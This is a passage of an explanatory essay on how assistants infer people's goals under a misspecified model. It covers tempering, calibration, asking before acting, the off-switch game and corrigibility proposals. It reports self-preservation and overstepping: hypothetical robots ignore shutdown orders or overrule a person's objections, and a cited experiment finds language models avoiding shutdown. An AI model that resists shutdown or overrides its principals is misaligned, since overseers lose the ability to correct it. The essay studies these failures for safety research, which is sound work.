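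An active-inference system already computes surprise, which is most of what this check needs. Under "prefers tea", Ana's evenings have an average surprise of 0.78. The system has to compare this with the average it would expect if the hypothesis were true. If Ana really chose tea 80% of the time, that average would be about 0.50, and the gap is again 3.5 standard deviations.

Too little surprise is also a sign that a hypothesis doesn't fit. If the assistant sets out tea every evening and Ana drinks it 90% of the time, the average surprise under "prefers tea" is 0.36. A system that checked only for high surprise would count this as a success. But over 200 evenings, Ana would drink tea 180 times when the hypothesis predicted 160, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations.

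A check detects only the kind of misfit it tests for. The model with a single fitted rate of tea passes the count perfectly because its rate was fitted to the observed 60%. If Ana's late evenings came in two stretches of ten, counting how often she changed drinks from one evening to the next would reveal the misfit, since the model predicts about 24 changes and there would be only four. If the late evenings fell at random, the drinks alone would not reveal it. The assistant would need to see the light in her study, and then notice that the model predicted 12 teas on the 20 evenings when the light was on and she had none. Trying every possible check would not solve the problem, because some would fail by chance, just as some irrelevant cues looked useful.

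Designers can also build a rough check into the posterior by adding a vague "something else" hypothesis. Suppose it allows Ana's share of tea to be anything from 0 to 100% and starts with a probability of 5%. After the 50 evenings, its probability is about 77%. For a real tea-lover who chose tea on 40 of those evenings, it would have fallen to 1.5%. A high probability suggests that the other hypotheses fit poorly, but it doesn't show what is missing, and the vague hypothesis also fits random late evenings perfectly well.

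### Agreement is not accuracy

Albarracin and colleagues built a safeguard into their Prisoner's Dilemma agents that looks like a check of this kind. An agent predicts its partner's next move by mixing two forecasts:

$$q_{\text{gated}} = r\,q_{\text{learned}} + (1 - r)\,q_{\text{static}}$$

The learned forecast comes from the particle filter, and the static forecast comes from a simpler model in which the partner just pursues its own payoff given how the agent has behaved so far. The reliability $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the particles' predictions come to agree. Early in a game the particles disagree, so the agent relies on the static model. The gate affects only the first step of a plan, because the program uses the static model for every later step.

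The paper sums up the design as "trust your model only when it has earned trust" and compares the gate to a scheme in which an agent relies more on its model of a partner as that model predicts better. But particles can agree and still be wrong. If the particles were Ana's two goals, nearly all the weight would be on "prefers tea" after 50 evenings. The forecast would be 80% tea with hardly any disagreement, and $r$ would be close to 1 even though the record had by then ruled that hypothesis out. Agreement mostly shows how much evidence the filter has processed. Requiring agreement protects against having too few observations, which is a problem in the first rounds of a game, but not against having the wrong model.

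A gate could use past accuracy instead. Suppose the assistant's fallback is to give tea and coffee 50% each, and it starts with equal trust in the fallback and the learned model. After each cup, it uses Bayes' rule to shift trust toward whichever had given that drink the higher probability. After Ana's 50 evenings, the fallback would lead by about 137 to 1, so $r$ would be below 1% and the forecast would return to even odds. For someone who did prefer tea and had it on 40 evenings, the learned model would lead by more than 7,000 to 1, so the gate would barely change its forecast.

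This still compares only two candidates, and both can be poor. With the partner who cooperates on even rounds and defects on odd ones, the filter forecasts cooperation at 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, while the static model nearly always predicts defection and scores about 0.5. An accuracy gate would correctly choose the filter. Showing that the filter had learned nothing useful requires comparing its score with a fixed standard, such as the score for always guessing 50%.

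### Giving the evidence less weight

A different remedy is to slow the growth of certainty itself. In a tempered posterior, the system raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_\eta(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \;\propto\; P(g)\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid g)\right]^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta = 0$ the system always keeps its prior. A power of 0.1 divides the logarithm of the odds by ten, so the million-to-one odds in Ana's case become about 4 to 1, or 80%.

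Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give a reason for doing this. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that the data came exactly from the model. If the model is only roughly right, it makes more sense to condition on the data being close to what one observed. They show that when relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures closeness, raising the likelihood to a fractional power gives approximately the same answer. *Physical Bayesian modelling of the non-linear matter distribution* (2018), a cosmology paper, explains that tempering amounts to using only a fraction of the galaxies, so it discards information. In the same way, a power of 0.1 makes 50 evenings with Ana count as five.

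A fixed power only delays the problem. After 500 evenings in the same proportions, the tempered odds would return to a million to one. To make the doubt last, designers have to lower the power as evenings accumulate. With a power of $5/(5+n)$ after $n$ evenings, for example, the record can never count for more than five evenings. The odds for Ana would then level off at about 4 to 1, and the odds for someone who really chose tea 80% of the time at about 64 to 1. But the limit of five evenings is the designers' guess about how far to trust the model.

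Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, propose learning the power from the data. Their first example is one where ordinary Bayesian inference does worse than it does with Ana. Half of the data points are noisy readings around zero, and the other half are exactly zero, but the model wrongly assumes equal noise everywhere. The best available hypothesis, a flat line, has a substantial prior. Yet as the data accumulate, the points at exactly zero, which look the easiest to explain, cause the posterior to move to ever more complicated curves that predict badly.

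Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. With 100 data points, it settled on about 0.4 and predicted well. In their experiments, it did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was correct. Using Bayes' rule to infer the power as another unknown did not lower it enough. They caution that whether such failures occur in real data needs further study.

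SafeBayes would probably not help Ana, however. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it chooses a power far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, which would be unexpected if the model were correct. In that sense they see it as a loose check of the model. Ana's posterior concentrates quickly and firmly on the wrong goal, so SafeBayes would probably not lower the power much. A rule that scored the assistant's overall forecasts would choose a low power, because those forecasts are best when "prefers tea" has a probability of only two-thirds. Different rules can thus choose different powers for the same evenings, and research on choosing the power has continued, from *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) to *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026).

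Tempering cannot add the missing goal to the list, whatever the power. At odds of 4 to 1, the assistant still ranks "prefers tea" first and forecasts tea at 68% every evening. That forecast is closer to the truth than 80%, but it is no better at distinguishing a late evening from a free one. Tempering makes the assistant less sure of a wrong answer, which helps mainly if the assistant behaves differently when it is unsure.

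### Robots that lower their confidence

Roboticists have tried something similar with the action precision, a number that most models fix in advance. If a robot infers it from behaviour instead, a low value can mean that the person is erratic, but it can also mean that none of the goals the robot is considering explains what the person is doing.

For Ana, the precision that best fits 60% tea is 0.29 instead of 1. At that value, the odds for "prefers tea" over 50 evenings are about 58 to 1. Lowering the precision makes each cup weaker evidence, as tempering does, but it also flattens the forecast for a tea-lover from 80% to 60%, which tempering does not change.

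In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this idea to steer a small drone around a walking person. The drone kept a probability for each of about ten values of the precision and updated these probabilities with every step the person took. It also gave older evidence less weight, so its confidence could recover. When its confidence was low, it predicted that the person might go almost anywhere and kept further away.

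The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the inferred precision with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10.

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions performed about equally well.
- When people stepped around a coffee spill that was not in the robot's model, the version with inferred precision almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer. It also reached its destination sooner.
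- When people visited two known goals and then an unknown one, the distances were similar, but the inferred version was several seconds faster.

These are good results for a single extra number, but the comparison favored it because the fixed values were at opposite extremes, and one in between might have done better. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method from predicting where people walk to learning what they want. They point out that even robots that track their uncertainty about a goal usually consider only which hypothesis is correct, not whether any is. Their robot infers the goal and the precision together. They hold the strength of the preferences fixed to keep it separate from precision,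 which makes precision values comparable across goals. The robot can signal that no hypothesis fits if the most probable precision is below a threshold under every goal.

In the first test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered only three things a person might care about: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the three goals, the robot's belief spread over all the goals at the lowest precision values.

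The method failed in two other cases. In the first, which used a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes incidentally kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot assigned high confidence to the goal of protecting the laptop. A system can therefore fail to detect that a goal is missing from its hypotheses when a goal it does include produces similar behaviour. In the second, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot's hypotheses did include, but they lowered it gradually instead of at once. The robot treated this as noise and could identify the goal only by combining all 12 demonstrations.

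For corrections made while the arm is moving, the full calculation is too slow, so Bobu and colleagues compare a person's push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the estimated precision, $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ measures how much people mind the effort. If the robot's model includes closeness to the table, a push straight down is efficient and $\hat\beta$ is high. If someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly, most of the effort seems wasted and $\hat\beta$ is low. The robot then barely changes its beliefs about the person's goal.

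A second group of 12 people each made single corrections, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot's hypotheses included what they were correcting. A third group of 12 taught the robot four tasks, using both this method and a fixed precision. The new method led to significantly lower regret when the robot's hypotheses left out the relevant goal, and the two methods did equally well when the goal was included. Participants also reported that with the new method the robot learned fewer things they had not meant to teach it, but they did not find that it completed the tasks better or understood them better. This is to be expected, since the method prevents wrong lessons but does not supply the right one.

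Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing goal from a wrong account of how people choose. For Ana, a precision of 0.29 could mean that she is fickle or that the model leaves out her working hours. They also warn that a robot with a longer and more flexible list of goals will more often find one that explains any single action, so it needs to observe a lot of varied behaviour to detect that no goal explains all of it. Their tests used a short list and simple movements, so the warning matters more for household assistants, whose models would have to be much richer.

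### Scoring confidence

A designer with records from many evenings can also test whether a system's probabilities can be trusted. Besides the Brier score, designers can use the log score, which is the average surprise the system already computes. Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability.

The Brier score and the log score differ in how heavily they penalize misplaced certainty. Suppose an assistant is right about 80% of households. If it claims to be 80% sure each time, its Brier score is 0.16 and its log score is 0.50. If it claims to be 99.9% sure, its Brier score rises only to 0.20, but its log score rises to 1.38. The log score is therefore better for detecting extreme overconfidence, though it becomes infinite if the system assigns zero probability to even one event that then happens.

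A single score combines calibration with how much the system knows, but a reliability diagram shows calibration separately. The designer groups forecasts by stated probability, such as all those near 80%, and plots how often the event occurred in each group. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. "Prefers tea" would produce a point at a stated probability of 80% and an observed frequency of 60%, which shows overconfidence.

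The diagram can also look perfect when the system has missed something important:

| Forecast for Ana | Brier score | Log score | Stated chance of tea when she works late (she never has it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% tea | 0.28 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Always 50% tea | 0.25 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Always 60% tea | 0.24 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 5% tea when she works late, 95% otherwise | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% |

The 60% forecast lies on the diagonal, yet it is 60 points too high on every late evening and 40 points too low on all other evenings. The last forecast is far more useful, although it is slightly too cautious and its points miss the diagonal a little. Pooling households can also hide errors. If half of a company's customers drink tea every evening and the other half drink it on 60% of evenings, an assistant that forecasts 80% for everyone is perfectly calibrated across the company even though its forecast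 is wrong for every customer.

Designers can look for such failures by scoring situations separately, such as weekdays, late hours or individual households, but only if their records identify those situations. If nobody recorded when Ana worked, the late evenings would stay mixed with the others.

All of these scores compare a forecast with something that happened. The assistant can see which drink Ana has, but nobody can observe her goal directly. Forecasting her drinks well doesn't establish that the assistant has her goal right, because she may be the misinformed coffee-lover.

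Experimenters usually avoid the difficulty by assigning the goal. Bobu and colleagues told their participants what to care about and, in the final study, showed them the movement to teach the robot. The researchers therefore had a correct answer to score against and could decide in advance whether to include it among the robot's hypotheses. But an assigned goal is simpler and more stable than most goals people have in their own kitchens. Ana's own account of her goal would be closer to what the assistant needs to know, though it might change with the wording of the question.

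The assistant can also score what a goal implies in situations it has not yet observed. If Ana prefers tea, she should still choose it about 80% of the time with a full coffee jar in front of her, and on late evenings as well as free ones. These forecasts can fail even when forecasts of ordinary evenings succeed. They test the assistant's whole account of her, including what it assumes she believes, so a failure doesn't show which part was wrong.

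The scorer also needs to be able to give an answer that the assistant did not consider. A scorer who had to mark Ana as either a tea-lover or a coffee-lover would probably choose tea, since she drinks it more often, and would count the assistant's near-certainty as correct.

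## When should the system ask, hold back or accept correction?

An assistant that cannot find what is missing from its model can still limit the damage. It can ask Ana before acting, prefer actions she can undo, or let her overrule it. In active inference, asking needs no special rule. Expected free energy has a second form, which Wen uses to rank plans:

$$G(\pi) = -E\big[D_{KL}[\,Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\,]\big] \;-\; E[\,\log P(o)\,]$$

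The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states, and the second is how well it expects outcomes to match its preferences. An unsure agent will therefore ask whenever the expected information outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

On average, though, the assistant can't learn more from an answer than the uncertainty it has left. When Ana's two goals are equally likely, that uncertainty is 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). After 20 evenings, when the probability of "prefers tea" is 0.996, it is 0.025 nats, and after 50 evenings it is 0.000014. If a question is worth asking only when it is expected to yield more than 0.1 nats, the assistant stops asking once tea leads by three cups. The calculation leaves out Ana's working hours, so the assistant assigns almost no value to asking even though it is wrong about her goal.

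### Cancelling the coffee

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to cancel Ana's regular coffee delivery. Cancelling is worth 1 if she prefers tea and −5 if she doesn't. Asking first is worth 0.9, slightly less than a correct cancellation, because it interrupts her. If $p$ is the probability of "prefers tea", the assistant acts without asking when

$$p - 5(1 - p) > 0.9, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.983$$

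At 0.996 confidence, the assistant estimates that cancelling is worth 0.98, so it cancels. But Ana actually needs coffee when she works late, so the true value of cancelling is −5. A three-cup lead for tea is enough to pass the threshold, and someone who has tea on 60% of evenings will reach that lead in about 15 evenings on average.

Higher stakes only delay the mistake. If the loss from a wrong cancellation were 50 instead of 5, the assistant would still ask after 20 evenings. After 50 evenings, when its odds are a million to one, it would skip the question if the loss were below about 100,000. Tempering helps by lowering the assistant's confidence after 50 evenings to 80%. With the original loss of 5, cancelling then has an expected value of −0.2, so the assistant asks.

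### Closed and open questions

The wording of the question matters too. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you prefer tea or coffee?" and expects a truthful answer 95% of the time. Ana has tea more often, so she says "Tea, I suppose." Her answer raises the odds from 256:1 to about 4,900:1, making the assistant more certain of a goal she does not have.

If the assistant asked, "Why did you have coffee last night?", she might answer, "I was working late." To use that answer, the assistant would have to add a state to its model and check it against the record, perhaps with a language model to interpret her words. But it has no reason to ask, because it calculates the value of every question using its two goals, so the limit of 0.025 nats also applies to this open question.

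The vague "something else" hypothesis would give the assistant a reason to ask. If that hypothesis starts at 5%, it reaches 18% after Ana's first 20 evenings, and "prefers tea" stands at 81%. The most the assistant could learn from a question rises to 0.50 nats, and the value of cancelling is now −0.12, so it asks. It would also ask some people unnecessarily, such as someone who really preferred tea and had it on 16 of the 20 evenings. After 50 such evenings, though, it would be sure enough to act. Designers would also have to make it ask the open question, since current language models rarely seek clarification unless told to.

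### Using past mistakes to decide when to ask

A system can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask, based on its record on earlier cases. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. The robot keeps a set of plausible answers and asks for help if more than one remains.

Suppose a company's assistants give tea a probability of 0.996 and coffee 0.004 in each of 99 customers' homes, and the company then asks those customers which drink they want. It ranks the probabilities the assistants gave to the correct answers from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as a cutoff. From then on, an assistant keeps every answer with at least that probability.

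- If 20 of the 99 customers wanted coffee, the 90th value is 0.004. Both drinks stay in the set, and the assistant asks.
- If only 5 wanted coffee, the 90th value is 0.996. Only tea stays, and the assistant acts.

The assistants were equally certain in both cases, but what they do depends on their track record. The set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model behind the probabilities is wrong. This is stronger protection than the posterior alone provides, but it requires the company to run a survey and some customers to answer a question.

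The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, as if they had all been shuffled together. That assumption could fail for Ana if she starts a new job, or after months of being served tea. The guarantee is also an average over households, so people who work late could make up most of the 10% of failures. The list of answers still needs a "neither" option.

### Caution about harm

In the sketch of Asimov's First Law by Da Costa and colleagues, the machine's caution comes from its risk term.

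Suppose the preferred distribution gives 99% to Ana being unharmed and 1% to her being harmed, and that cancelling the coffee harms her unless she prefers tea. If the assistant puts the probability that she prefers tea at 0.5, the risk of cancelling is 1.61. If it puts that probability at 0.996, the risk falls to 0.002, and the assistant loses almost all its reason for caution. If it knew that cancelling would harm her, the risk would be 4.6.

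Because the term rewards a match with the preferred distribution, it also gives a zero chance of harm a score of 0.010, slightly worse than the score for a 0.4% chance. Designers who notice this can make the difference negligible by setting the preferred chance of harm much closer to zero.

Da Costa and colleagues also point out that the machine may not protect a person from harm she cannot foresee, because it plans only as far ahead as it estimates she does. They suggest limiting the machine's powers until it understands people. This seems sensible, provided that someone other than the machine judges when it does, since Ana's assistant estimates that it understands her after only three cups.

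### Actions that Ana can undo

If Ana is away and the assistant can't ask, it could pause the delivery for a week instead of cancelling it. A pause might be worth 0.8 if she prefers tea and −0.5 if she doesn't. At even odds, pausing is worth 0.15 and cancelling −2, so the assistant pauses. If it assigns a probability of 0.996 to her preferring tea, pausing is worth 0.79 and cancelling 0.98, so it cancels. Giving the assistant a reversible option is therefore not enough to prevent an overconfident cancellation.

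A fixed penalty above 0.2 on irreversible actions would change that, because the assistant would then choose the pause however certain it was. Each real tea-lover loses 0.2 from the pause, but the pause is still better overall if the assistant is wrong about more than roughly 4% of the households where it is certain. The pause also brings coffee back into the house, so the assistant might see Ana drink some. The designers still have to decide which actions count as irreversible, and they could get that wrong too.

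A more general safeguard is to limit how hard the machine optimizes. Cross and colleagues use a railway junction, where a controller sets two switches, to show why this might be desirable. People value the four possible results at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The controller's values match on the first three, but it gives the crash a value of 1, so a powerful optimizer will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, any tolerance for disagreement between the machine's values and theirs, even about a single state, can allow values that lead to catastrophe. They do not show that training is likely to produce such values.

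They recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of what human housekeepers do is at most ten times as likely as a housekeeper to take any given action, however wrong its model of Ana is. This bound gives little protection if housekeepers often do harmful things, and the quantilizer loses some of the benefit when its model is right. The bound can also be weak when there are few options. If the four results at the junction start out equally likely and the controller draws from the top half, it causes a crash half the time. Its average value to people is 0.45, which is better than the optimizer's 0 but worse than the 0.5 from setting the switches at random.

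### Why an uncertain machine would defer

The remaining safeguard is to let the person stop or correct the machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that a machine can have its own incentive to allow this. In their game, a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the game covers any decision a machine can hand to a person, so it also applies to the coffee delivery.

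If the person always decides in her own interest, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting, because she allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth adds that Rob might mishear her answer. The last column below shows how often he can mishear before asking stops being worthwhile.

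| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, if he always hears correctly | Misheard answers at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

So a confident robot still has a reason to defer, but a very small error on the person's side, or on the line between them, can outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its gain from waiting is

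$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrides the robot's choice. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge. The second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random, like lightning. As the variance shrinks to zero the first term vanishes, and a robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

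"The Off-Switch Game" accepts that a robot may resist being switched off when the robot is right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the paper warns designers that an agent with too much confidence in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct", and it leaves cases where the robot's model is wrong to future work.

Suppose Ana objects to the cancellation after 20 evenings, and the assistant gives her "no" the same weight as a cup, assuming that either goes against her preference one time in five. The odds for "prefers tea" fall from 256:1 to 64:1. The assistant still estimates the value of cancelling at 0.91, compared with 0 for keeping the delivery, so it cancels anyway. She would have to object three times to stop it, or nine times after 50 evenings. If the designers instead assumed that spoken objections match her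 preference 99% of the time, she would need to object once after 20 evenings and three times after 50.

### The dispute over wrong models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes disobey. People give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot that infers those preferences correctly can do better than one that always obeys. They also simulated robots with incorrect models of a person's preferences. A robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

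Ana's assistant would make the same mistake, because it would take her request for coffee on a late evening for a slip.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model of a person's preferences. A robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most probable should agree with almost any first order it receives, since some set of preferences usually makes that order the best choice. Their robot therefore obeys for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often it would have followed each order if it had seen only that one. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of the loss from missing features and caused no long-run loss when none were missing. They advise erring towards obedience, with a model that is too rich rather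 than too simple.

Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such assurances fail when people most need them. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so it reads the −50 as +54. Nothing the person says can correct the error, so the robot takes the gamble and ignores her order to shut down. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is enough to make her expected payoff from the whole game negative.

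If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down when it disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9 to her. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the shutdown button, the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, every robot shuts itself down, including the sound ones. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises its total reward.

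Carey also gives a counterexample to the trial period, in which the assistant records ordinary and decaffeinated coffee as the same drink. It predicts Ana's "coffee" perfectly on late evenings, passes the test, and then serves her decaf.

Milli and colleagues disagree with Carey less than *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests when it describes the two sides as divided over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues show that a robot does better by using its own judgement when its model is right, and their simulations show that it does worse when the model is wrong. Carey asks what should still work after everything else has failed, and it seems unwise to let that depend on the part most likely to be wrong. Carey proposes a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify.

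Later work has added conditions to the original result. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a machine will shut down when it should if, among other things, the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and the machine knows what the person has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side sees only part of the situation, a machine can have reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Ana and her assistant are in this position, since it can't see her workload and she can't see its model. Neth adds that a machine might not value learning, for example if its designers made it averse to risk or if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

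### Correction that does not depend on the goal

Wen claims that the drive to minimize surprise makes active-inference agents responsive to correction, but an agent can also reduce its surprise by dismissing an objection as noise or by steering the person until she stops objecting. Wen's proposal to store preferences in plain language seems more useful. Ana could then write "coffee when I work late" herself, so the assistant would not have to infer it, though someone would still have to test whether the assistant acted on what she wrote.

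Several recent proposals treat accepting correction as a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims for a system that stays open to shutdown and modification without first having to learn everything people value. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes a machine already trying to serve a person's interests, and building one is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the machine no preference between longer and shorter runs. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this requires no uncertainty about the goal, so false certainty would not undermine it. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and still fail to ensure correction.

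*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the machine should be uncertain, so that it has a reason to defer, and should also give a shutdown command strict priority over every other task. Under this rule, Ana's first "no" would stop the cancellation, however likely the system thought it was to be right. A mistaken "no", or one from a visiting child, would also stop the system, which would do little harm in a kitchen but could do a great deal in a moving car.

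In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the shutdown problem is serious enough to justify the performance lost to technical fixes. Thorstad questions the claim that machines would resist shutdown even when their actions threaten humanity's survival. The main evidence discussed is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 language models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Instructing Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. In a separate test by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining to three models how to shut down removed their resistance.

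Thorstad reasonably concludes that one task with no serious harm at stake is weak evidence about catastrophe. The results do suggest that a clear priority rule can work much better than leaving a model to weigh shutdown against its task. But those models had received conflicting instructions, which better wording could resolve. The experiment did not test a case like that of Ana's assistant, which would overrule her because it was sure it knew what she wanted.
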